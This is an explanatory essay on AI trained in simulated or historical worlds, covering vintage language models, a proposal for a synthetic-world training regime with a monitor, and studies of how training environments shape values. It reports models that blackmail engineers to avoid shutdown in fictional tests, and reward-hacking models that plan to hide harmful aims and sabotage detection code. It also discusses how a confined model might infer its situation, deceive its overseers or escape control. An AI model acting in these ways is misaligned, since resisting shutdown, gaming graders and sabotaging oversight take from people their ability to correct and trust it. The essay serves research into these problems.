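
Models did worse when the later knowledge mattered only indirectly. On multiple-choice questions about the consequences of events, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right answer about half the time with the plain instruction, but only a quarter of the time when it was also told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the model recall the facts it is supposed to ignore. This would be a serious problem in a simulated world, where developers want to test agents that reason well. A vintage model, by contrast, is supposed to lack the later knowledge altogether.

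In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest vintage model they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

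In June 2026, a second team released TypewriterLM, a language model trained on text that stops at 1913, the year before the First World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens, most of it from the 19th century. Because they had so little text, they went through it about two and a half times in training. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, so the model represents mainly the part of the American and British past recorded in books that a university chose to keep.

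Old text is also poor training material because the software that transcribes scanned pages, known as optical character recognition, handles stained paper and newspaper columns badly. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems based on language models make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training on old text. The team is therefore building its own transcription system for historical documents.

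### Temporal leakage

Information from after the cutoff can get into the training data in other ways, which researchers call temporal leakage. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a modern book, or an 1850 novel may come with a 1990 introduction. Talkie's developers built a filter that discarded documents containing telltale sequences of words, but it missed some.

When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws. It gave the wrong year for two of them, so it may have learned only fragments about his presidency. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter model in one place and to the 13-billion-parameter model they released in another. The released model had probably learned something about Roosevelt's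 presidency too, because Luo and colleagues recorded an answer about his New Deal from its chat version in an early run of their own tests. Levine's team also found that the released model had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

TypewriterLM's developers took more precautions. They removed library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and publishers' details, and built the model's vocabulary of word fragments from the old texts alone. Even so, the model's output included the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The developers traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a government series that began in 1882. The catalogue listed later volumes under that starting date, so they passed the filter. An earlier version of the model produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the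 journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, had the same cataloguing problem. It also gave the correct year, 1919, for the founding of the International Labour Organization, and the team has not found the source.

To look for leaks systematically, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. Their first measure was how much each description surprised a model. A language model gives a probability to every piece of text it reads. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability and adding up the results gives a total, here called NLL, that is high when the text is unexpected. The score is then

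surprise = NLL / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes),

where dividing by ln 2 converts the total into bits. If a model gave every one-byte letter a probability of one half, the score would be 1, and a probability of one quarter would make it 2. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 on events before its cutoff and talkie 1.14, and both averaged about 1.6 on later events. The rise suggests that the cutoffs mostly hold. However, an average says little about individual leaks, because a model could know a dozen later events without noticeably changing it. Unfamiliar words such as "television" would also raise the score.

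The second measure was recall. The researchers dropped every event whose description contained a year, and every event that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could not identify and date. They asked the vintage models about the remaining 1,744 events and had Gemini mark the answers. A strict pass required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the detail. The results below are for post-trained versions of the models.

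| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A model can leak only what it can recall. Mr. Chatterbox, a small model trained on Victorian texts, leaks almost nothing about later events, but it also recalls almost nothing about earlier ones. Talkie's result is more impressive because it recalled a third of the earlier events by the strict standard and none of the later ones. By the relaxed standard, it leaked about nine of 1,025 events. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as these models grow, because a larger model needs more text and retains more of it.

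Whether a rate below 1% is good enough depends on the purpose. A historian who wants to know how people wrote about trade in 1900 can tolerate a few stray facts, but a simbox has to keep out the idea that the world might be a computer simulation run by people who are watching, and a single essay could reveal it.

A cutoff date is also a crude way to keep out an idea. *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818, and Samuel Butler imagined machines evolving minds of their own in 1872. By 1923, Karel Čapek's play that introduced the word "robot" was available in English, and in it manufactured workers rise up and kill their makers. Descartes wondered in the 17th century whether a powerful demon was faking everything he saw. A model could learn all of these ideas from books that really are old, even without the word "computer".

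### How modern habits return through post-training

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and is bad at answering questions. Teaching it to converse usually takes thousands of example dialogues, and the easiest source of these is a modern model. Those dialogues would introduce modern facts and modern ideas of how an assistant should talk.

Levine and colleagues first turned old sources with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing, into questions and answers, and trained talkie on them. To make it better at following instructions, they then had it answer a range of prompts while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and adjusted it towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and another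 Claude model. The team concedes that this process makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After going through it, an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists common on the web.

TypewriterLM's developers tried to prevent this by restricting the words in its training answers. Each answer has to come from a particular historical passage, and every word in it must appear either in that passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. For example, an answer could say that bees leave the hive in summer only if the passage contained "bees", "leave", "hive" and "summer". A program discards answers that break the rule, though it allows for different forms of a word and for scanning errors.

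The questions are less strictly historical. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for anachronisms. The team then used these pairs to teach TypewriterLM to write questions itself. After a modern model removed the incoherent pairs, this added another 287,860. To train the model on longer conversations, the team used dialogues from catechisms, Dickens and the ancient satirist Lucian, along with parliamentary debates from 1853 to 1864, with the politicians' own words as the assistant's lines.

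The rule keeps modern words out of the answers, but a modern model was still used to help select which questions and answers were good enough to keep. If that selection favoured polite, balanced passages over angry or devout ones, TypewriterLM would end up more like a modern assistant even if it used no modern words. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss leaked modern social values. It is easy to test a model for knowledge of the Civil Rights Act, but much harder to tell whether the views on race in its answers date from 1913, because people disagreed about race then.

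The strict method seems to make a model somewhat less capable. GPT-1900 was trained with answers that a modern model had written freely. In comparisons between the two, a modern judge preferred TypewriterLM 42% or 46.5% of the time, depending on the version. That is close to even, but TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900. Levine's team hopes that larger vintage models will eventually be able to judge each other, so that no modern model is needed.

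### From one century to another

Vintage models also show, on a small scale, how a model trained on one world handles another. Talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. The developers think that transcription errors and differences in subject matter account for the rest. They have released both models under the name talkie-lm, so other researchers can make the same comparison.

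The most relevant test for a simbox is programming, because Byrnes worried about the moment when an AI with no concept of computation acquires one. Levine and colleagues gave a series of vintage models a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than their modern twins but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that it had some grasp of inverse operations, which mathematicians understood long before 1930.

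So an AI could start learning to program from a few examples even if its developers had kept every mention of computers out of its training. But the test doesn't address Byrnes's main concern, which was whether a model's values would survive the discovery, because a model that can write one line of code has discovered little.

Even old-fashioned wording can change how well a model performs. Luo and colleagues took 2,048 multiple-choice questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing and had Claude rewrite them in the style of an earlier century, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth. The two versions were meant to be equally difficult. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% correct to 54%, while TypewriterLM rose from 36% to 40% and talkie hardly changed. Developers who test a modern model in a simulated medieval village may therefore see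 it make mistakes that it would not make in an office, and could easily misread some as flaws in its character.

### Period values and uncertain identities

People want to rerun history in the hope of getting human values out of it, but human values have varied a great deal. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reported that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack had found serious historical distortions in talkie, and described the model as exclusionary, racist and sexist. Talkie's developers had warned that it reflects the culture and values of its sources. If Cannell's agents grew up in an accurate copy of 1900, the most considerate of them might still think that women should not vote. The judges would have to decide whether that counted against the agent's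 design or only against its upbringing.

ProgressGym, an older project that Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, tried to follow such changes over a much longer period, using nine centuries of text and 18 historical models. They wanted to know whether an AI could keep up with changing moral views, or even anticipate the next change, rather than locking in the views of its own time. But they made each model by further training a modern Llama model on the text of one century. The 13th-century model was trained on web text before medieval text, so its values are at best a mixture of modern and medieval ones.

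Vintage models mix periods too. TypewriterLM's texts cover more than 200 years, and no real person in 1913 had learned equally from the early 1700s and the early 1900s. When its developers asked it to define words whose meanings had changed, its answers reflected different decades. It defined "train" as a row of carriages behind a locomotive, but still defined "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses.

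Talkie also does not seem to know what period it belongs to. In *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, Landymore quotes David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, as saying that it cannot examine itself well enough to work out its own cutoff date. Duvenaud attributes this to the model's limited intelligence, and nobody hid the clues, so it gives little reason to think a cleverer AI could be kept ignorant of its situation. A cleverer model might notice that its newest newspapers all stop in the same December, or that it is a machine that can hold a conversation and no such machine exists in anything it has read.

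In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asks talkie who it is while turning individual neurons up or down. The replies include an Egyptian cleanser of sins, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Breen's project picked out replies for their strangeness, and he warns that the samples do not show how common such personas are. Still, changing one neuron out of more than half a million was enough to produce some of the replies in his library, so talkie's identity may not be very stable. That would matter in a simbox, where the judges want to attribute an action to a settled character.

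### A library does not react

A simulated village can test an AI's conduct because the neighbours respond to what it does. If it hoards grain, they may stop lending it tools. But the text of *Oliver Twist* stays the same however badly a model guesses the next word in training. The model can read about thousands of thefts and their consequences without ever having stolen anything or been caught.

During Talkie's post-training, Claude, a model built in 2026, judged whether Talkie followed instructions. This was the only feedback Talkie received on its own responses. TypewriterLM received none, because its post-training consisted of imitating fixed answers. Both models are therefore tests of how well developers can control what an AI knows. Neither team tested how its model would behave as an agent with a task to carry out and other people's interests at stake.

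The present models would probably make poor agents, but larger ones may do better. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model in the summer of 2026 at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. In September, their website still described the release as planned. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

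Such a model could play the people in one of Cannell's text adventures, or it could be the agent being tested. Its developers could train it on existing texts instead of paying people to invent a library. But much of what people printed in English before 1931 teaches that God sees every act and will judge it after death, the belief Cannell most wants to keep from his agents.

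## An invented world with no facts about ours

A model trained only on books from before 1931 would still know a good deal about today's world, such as where London is, how governments work and what people fear. *We Should Train Frontier AIs on a Synthetic World, Not Ours*, posted by the forum user ZZZZZZ in June 2026, proposes to keep all of this from the most powerful models.

Today's models would first write an internally consistent fictional world, very different from ours. The next model would train only on that world. For real work, its operators would put the few facts each task required in its prompt, which would keep those facts out of its weights. Each generation of models would also help rewrite the world for the next and remove inconsistencies. A separate model would monitor the trained model for signs that it suspected its world was fictional, so that the operators could shut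 it down.

ZZZZZZ argues that AI companies now train their models in the worst possible order. They first train a model on the whole human record, from which it learns that it is an AI in a laboratory and that its operators can switch it off, and then try to persuade it not to use this knowledge. The proposal is meant to manage an AI that nobody trusts, and doesn't claim to make one trustworthy. ZZZZZZ proposes putting the model to work while keeping it ignorant of our world, whereas Cannell would only test the inhabitants of his simbox.

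### Whether a gap shows what is missing

Most people first object that nobody can hide reality from a superintelligence, because facts are connected. Liron Shapira, who hosts an online debate show about AI risk, made this objection when ZZZZZZ put an early version of the idea to him in April 2026. In *Live Q&A*, he imagines people who know all of modern science except the theory of relativity. He says they would soon run into contradictions, and gives an example from electromagnetism.

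Two equal electric charges at rest side by side repel each other. An observer moving at right angles to the line between them sees two parallel currents, which also attract each other magnetically. This attraction cancels a fraction v²/c² of the repulsion, where v is the observer's speed and c is the speed of light, or 36% at six-tenths of the speed of light. But Newton's mechanics requires the total force to be the same for this observer as for one at rest relative to the charges. A clever enough physicist could work out the missing theory from that contradiction.

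ZZZZZZ replies that this objection applies to a different plan, that of removing one fact from our world, where a model could infer the fact from the gap it leaves. Gaps in a wholly invented world don't correspond to real facts, so a model that investigates them learns nothing it could use against us. Shapira agrees that teaching an AI "everything except X" would fail, but doubts that a complete alternative world would do much better.

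Some experimental evidence supports the claim that a gap reveals the missing fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between known cities and five others identified only by code names. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, and none of the statements revealed which cities the code names stood for. The trained models could still name the hidden cities, the countries they were in and what people ate there far more often than chance. They identified "City 50337" as Paris, for example. The researchers used the hidden city to represent a dangerous fact that a developer had censored. They also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and on complicated problems.

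GPT-3.5 only had to match a code name to Paris, a city it already knew about. Discovering something that appears nowhere in the training data is harder. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models had only a limited ability to derive new knowledge from facts they had learned in training.

Some researchers have tried the relativity case itself. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model trained only on text from before 1900. Its developer gave it descriptions of effects that physicists of the time could already observe, and of the lift thought experiment that later led Einstein to general relativity. The model once wrote that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of the period.

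Human physicists also needed more than an unexplained result to find a new theory. In 1887, Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's alternative, special relativity, came 18 years after the experiment. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that there was too little data to infer general relativity, so someone had to guess its starting assumptions. He thinks that language models could deduce the consequences of such guesses but cannot make them.

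Despite these failures, both sides are probably right that deleting single facts would not work for long, because an AI could fill the gaps. In May 2026, four months after Zahavy wrote, an AI overturned an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan as calling this a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. Physicists did eventually find relativity, and ZZZZZZ is planning for an AI that reasons better than they do.

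### What a model could learn from an invented world

The other half of the argument is that a model can't use gaps in an invented world to infer facts about ours. This seems right for particular facts. In 2018, researchers at MIT showed an "AI physicist" a ball bouncing in several simulated worlds. According to BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2*, it derived the laws of each world, but those laws contained no information about MIT. Similarly, if every city in Treutlein's experiment had been fictional, the model could have drawn an accurate map of a fictional planet without learning that Paris exists.

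The argument is weaker for more general conclusions. If two of the world's histories disagree about who won a battle, that reveals nothing about Earth, but a thousand mistakes of the same kind suggest that one author wrote all the histories. A model could then conclude, without a single fact about us, that somebody had made its world for a purpose. Shapira points out that people already take seriously the idea that they live in a simulation, even though they lack evidence for it. He expects a world made by humans to give an AI plenty of evidence.

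Some knowledge also has to be the same in both worlds. A world consistent enough to teach good reasoning must contain arithmetic and logic. Mathematicians worked out the theory of computation from logic before anyone built an electronic computer. A capable inhabitant of the invented world could do the same, and then wonder what was computing its own world.

ZZZZZZ concedes that a superintelligence would eventually recognize any synthetic world as synthetic, and relies on the monitor to catch it when it does. The invented world is meant only to keep the model from having an accurate picture of the people it might want to deceive. A particular concern in ZZZZZZ is slow manipulation, in which no single step looks suspicious. This is harder for a model that knows nothing about its targets except that they must exist.

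### Traces of human writing

The models that write the first synthetic world will have learned from human text, so their writing will show human habits. If they write in English, even the vocabulary will carry traces of our history, since "July" comes from Julius Caesar and "sandwich" from an English earl. ZZZZZZ calls such traces a serious problem. It would be disastrous for the plan if a model reconstructed the real world from them, and ZZZZZZ says that the safety margin is not large.

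Shapira gives two examples of models inferring a lot from very little information. One model identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from a short sample of her unpublished writing, and another identified a city in Belize from a picture of a foggy sky. Both probably relied on having seen similar material before. A model that had read only invented books could not name Piper, though it might well notice that thousands of supposedly different authors wrote alike.

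The traces become more useful once prompts contain real facts. A model that has to process an invoice dated July can infer that its own calendar came from somewhere else. Some evidence favours the plan here. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse when given up to 200 of the statements in a prompt than when trained on thousands of them. But they did not let it reason step by step about the prompt, as current models routinely do.

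Training itself also gives a model clues about its situation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe a behaviour they have been trained to display. A model that developers reward for answering strangers' questions might therefore infer that this is its purpose, whatever world its books describe.

ZZZZZZ proposes that each generation of models find and remove the traces of us in the synthetic world. It is hard to see which model could do this. A model that knows human writing can recognise its traces, but it also knows our world and could leave messages in the text for its successors. A model trained in the synthetic world could not leave such messages, which is ZZZZZZ's answer to the worry that an untrustworthy model might sabotage the next one. But that model also could not tell a trace of us from an ordinary feature of its own world. ZZZZZZ would have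 it remove suspicious patterns whether or not they mean anything, but a world without patterns would teach a model very little. Developers of models trained on old text have a simpler job, since they can check for events after a known date. Even so, Zhang notes that a model meant to know nothing after 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

### Useful work, competitors and theft

One commenter on the proposal thought it would be harder to avoid training any AIs on the real world than to train one on a synthetic world, because avoiding it would mean giving up almost every current use of AI. ZZZZZZ answered that many of those uses could continue if a weaker AI that knew our world chose the relevant concepts for each task and passed them on, but added that this would be hard to do.

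Skills learned in artificial settings sometimes transfer. *Agent World Model*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes 1,000 automatically generated practice environments, including a simulated online shop, bank and hospital scheduler. Agents trained in them did well on three test suites that other researchers had built for different applications. But the simulated hospital scheduler has patients, doctors and appointments, like a real one, and the agents almost certainly began as language models trained on ordinary text. ZZZZZZ's model would not know what a hospital was. It might still be excellent at pure mathematics, which requires no knowledge of our world, but for most other work the operators would first have to explain a large part of human life.

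ZZZZZZ most hopes that the confined models would help make people more intelligent, and that these people would then find a proper solution to AI safety. This use makes the problem worse, because a model would have to learn in detail how human brains work, and few facts about us would be more useful to a manipulator.

Other companies would also have to cooperate, because training one model without facts about our world does not protect anyone from a rival's model that has them. ZZZZZZ expects the approach to cost far more than cutting corners, and does not expect competing companies to adopt it unprompted. The post presents it partly as something to offer companies that would ignore a request to stop.

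ZZZZZZ's main concern is theft. The precautions all depend on how the operators run the model, and a thief who copied the weights could describe the real world to it and leave the monitor off. Stealing any powerful model is dangerous, but one with good values might still refuse to do harm. This model would have behaved well only because it knew too little to do otherwise. ZZZZZZ concludes that even a working version would be "insanely reckless".

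### Changing the examples instead

*A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a forum post from 2024, also proposes training a model on text that AI has written or edited, but for almost the opposite reason. The author wants the model to know our world thoroughly, including its crimes, and to learn, from a huge number of examples, that AIs do not behave that way. The title comes from an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that simple methods with more data and computing power usually beat ingenious ones.

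The argument begins with the claim that evolution made people cooperative but also capable of lying and seeking power when it benefits them. A model trained to predict human writing learns to imitate all of this. Later training makes the bad behaviour less likely, but a suitable prompt can still bring it back. The proposed solution is to put good behaviour into the training data from the start.

In the simplest version, everyone in the data, human or not, would care above all about the well-being of humanity. The author rejects this because the resulting AI would never have met a real person. When it did, it might be bitterly disappointed, decide we were impostors, or try to change our nature.

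The proposed data therefore contains human characters, who behave as real people do, and AI characters, who always act for the good of humanity and comment whenever a human does something selfish. Markers in the text show which kind is speaking, and when the model is in use, the software lets it write only as an AI. If a starving man with a knife stops a rich stranger in a park, the model should be able to predict what the man will say but never adopt his motives.

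Millidge (2024), in *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data*, notes that developers can use generated text both to clean up messy human data and to supply kinds of writing that people rarely produce. The question is how much it would cost to do this for an entire training set. The "Bitter Lesson" author assumes that a human-level AI needs 10¹⁵ tokens, equivalent to ten billion books. At $10,000 a book, human writers would cost $100 trillion. An AI would need about ten passes through the text, a quarter of them writing and the rest checking. At 2024 prices of $7.50 per million tokens written and $2.50 per million read, that is

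2.5 × 10⁹ × $7.50 + 7.5 × 10⁹ × $2.50 ≈ $38 billion,

compared with perhaps $100 billion for the training run itself. The author thinks that a tenth of the data, or even a thousandth, might be enough to teach a model how AIs behave, with ordinary human text making up the rest. ZZZZZZ could not save money this way, because the synthetic world must not contain any ordinary human text.

Critics of the 2024 post worried more about the data's quality than its price. One argued that the people and models writing such a dataset would make systematic mistakes, which the trained AI would then learn. The author had suggested having several AIs check one another. If each of three AIs fails independently with probability p, at least two fail together with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about 0.03% when p is 1%. But AIs trained on the same flawed examples would tend to fail on the same occasions,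 and if they always did, three would be no safer than one. The author accepted this and hoped that the first AI would be good enough to help correct the data for the next.

### Where bad behaviour comes from

"Bitter Lesson" argues that AIs behave badly because they imitate people, so better examples should produce better AIs. ZZZZZZ thinks that a capable mind will come up with deception and escape whatever it has read, and that only ignorance of our world can make such ideas less dangerous. Shapira agrees with ZZZZZZ about the cause. Lying is often an effective way to get what one wants, and a good enough planner will notice this without having read about liars.

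For present models, the evidence favours the first view. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) concludes that this happened largely because later training had failed to remove something already in the pre-trained model, rather than because it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. That does not settle whether the models were copying selfish people or the villainous machines of science fiction. Anthropic now also trains its models on stories of well-behaved AIs, a change that the "Bitter Lesson" author welcomed in *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026).

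More capable models may be different. A commenter on that post expected that a clever enough AI would work out reasons to behave badly, even if it had never seen another AI do so. Reward hacking already shows that models can discover some kinds of cheating by trial and error, without an example to copy.

If ZZZZZZ is right about the cause, good examples may stop working just when AI becomes most dangerous. Even then, hiding the facts about our world has a drawback, because an AI would need much the same knowledge to care for people as to manipulate them. "Bitter Lesson" kept thieves and liars in the data so that the AI would understand the people it was supposed to help. ZZZZZZ's model would have to learn what is good for people from its prompt, and it would have good reason to suspect that whoever wrote the prompt had also written its world.

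## How the design of a training environment changes a model's values

A training environment can teach a model things unrelated to the tasks in it. For example, experiments since 2025 have shown that a coding exercise can make a model more willing to deceive people in conversations that don't involve code, and that adding one sentence of instruction can largely prevent this. Other experiments have changed the examples a model learns from or the agents it works beside.

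### What a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They used coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones with graders they knew were flawed. An automatic test checks the program the model writes, but the model can make the test report success without solving the problem. To make sure the model would find these flaws, the researchers first told it about such tricks, either in the prompt or by training it on made-up documents that described them. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning.

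The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, its reasoning in about half of the responses included a plan to hide harmful aims behind a friendly answer. They also had it work as a coding agent on software for safety research, including the code for their own paper. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work, for instance by weakening a program meant to detect reward hacking. In fictional scenarios, it cooperated with people who wanted help doing harm.

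MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model conventional safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Developers who tested a village AI mainly by talking to it could therefore badly misjudge its behaviour.

The finding that matters most for designing simulated worlds came from adding a line to the training prompt that told the model reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, and did so more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this "inoculation prompting". Their explanation is that in the human writing a model first learns from, people who break rules to get ahead tend to do other bad things too, so training a model to cheat when cheating is forbidden also makes it more like those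 people in other ways. Cheating that is permitted, like bluffing in poker, doesn't have the same associations.

Two environments with the same tasks and the same rewards can produce different values, even if the model does nearly the same things in both. This is awkward for Cannell's simbox, where agents have to believe that their world is real. Suppose an agent learns to pass off chaff as grain when it contributes its share to the common store. The designers can't tell it that the village is only a game and the theft doesn't count. They could make this kind of cheating an accepted local custom, like bluffing in a market, but only for loopholes they already knew about, and it would be simpler to close those. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misconduct, and so did more varied safety training.

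### Good examples and the reasons for them

Anthropic looked for training examples that would stop its models from blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios. Its tests gave a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the model on cases like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and the researchers selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The model's choices in these transcripts were no better than before, but it explained them more often.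 Training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

In another set of examples, the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asked the model for advice. The model gave a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. A small number of these conversations worked as well as a much larger number of near-copies of the test, even though the tests required the model to act on its own with software tools and the examples were ordinary conversations.

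| Training material | Tokens | Rate of misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice also generalised better, and the model trained this way had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broad automated audit of the experimental models. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere. Anthropic considers this risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had received this kind of training. It almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar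 situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

The advice had to be good for the training to work. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

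Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, an approach similar to the "Bitter Lesson" proposal but on a smaller scale. None of the stories was written around blackmail or the other tests. Many showed an AI getting through a difficult conversation, and narrated what it was thinking and how it dealt with criticism or set limits. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

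Such a model seems to partly learn about a character instead of becoming one. It gave one answer when asked what Claude believed and another when asked what it believed itself. In a separate test, Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An agent raised in a simulated village might likewise learn how a good villager behaves, then stop behaving that way once it finds out it was never one.

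### Whether the lessons last and spread

Teaching a model good values early is of little use if later training erases them. Anthropic tested whether this happens by training several versions of a small model on documents about the constitution and then putting them through reinforcement learning. These versions kept their advantage over one that had not seen the documents. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

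Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a less encouraging result from later training on unrelated material. They tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, compassion towards animals, a value that ordinary safety training mostly ignores. After training on about 3,000 documents such as institutional reports, the model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. It also became more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents did not cover. After further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following, its advantage over the question-and-answer version disappeared. The comparison is also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

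Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on what happens inside its models, wrote this seven months after the company published its results on advice and stories. By then Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task as two of the causes. Training on conversations can improve a model's behaviour in a blackmail test without improving it in every situation.

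Some fixes do work outside the setting they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers had already defined these faults and could measure them, so the agents could tell when a method was working. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for how an AI will behave once it governs a village or a country.

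Variety in the training environment seems to help even if it looks irrelevant. Most of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of plain conversations. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and longer, more varied instructions to some of these conversations, without changing the users' requests. The tools were of no use for those requests, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the tests of misconduct, which did require it to use tools. This supports Cannell's plan to raise agents in many different worlds and suggests that the worlds should differ in more than the moral problems they pose.

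### A society of agents that correct one another

An AI in a simulated village would learn from its neighbours as well as from its tasks. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a model this way. Its system, SANDBOX, contained three societies, each with 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent received a question on a controversial or risky subject and drafted an answer. Its neighbours rated the draft and explained their ratings, and the agent then revised it. Each agent also remembered its earlier answers, which helped keep its opinions consistent.

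The researchers turned the drafts, criticisms and revisions into 169,000 training examples for a separate model with 7 billion parameters. It learned in three stages: to prefer the better answers, to criticise answers, and to correct bad ones. The first and last stages used a formula that compares the best-rated answer to a question with each of the others:

loss = J_best + λ × Σ max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) × M, 0).

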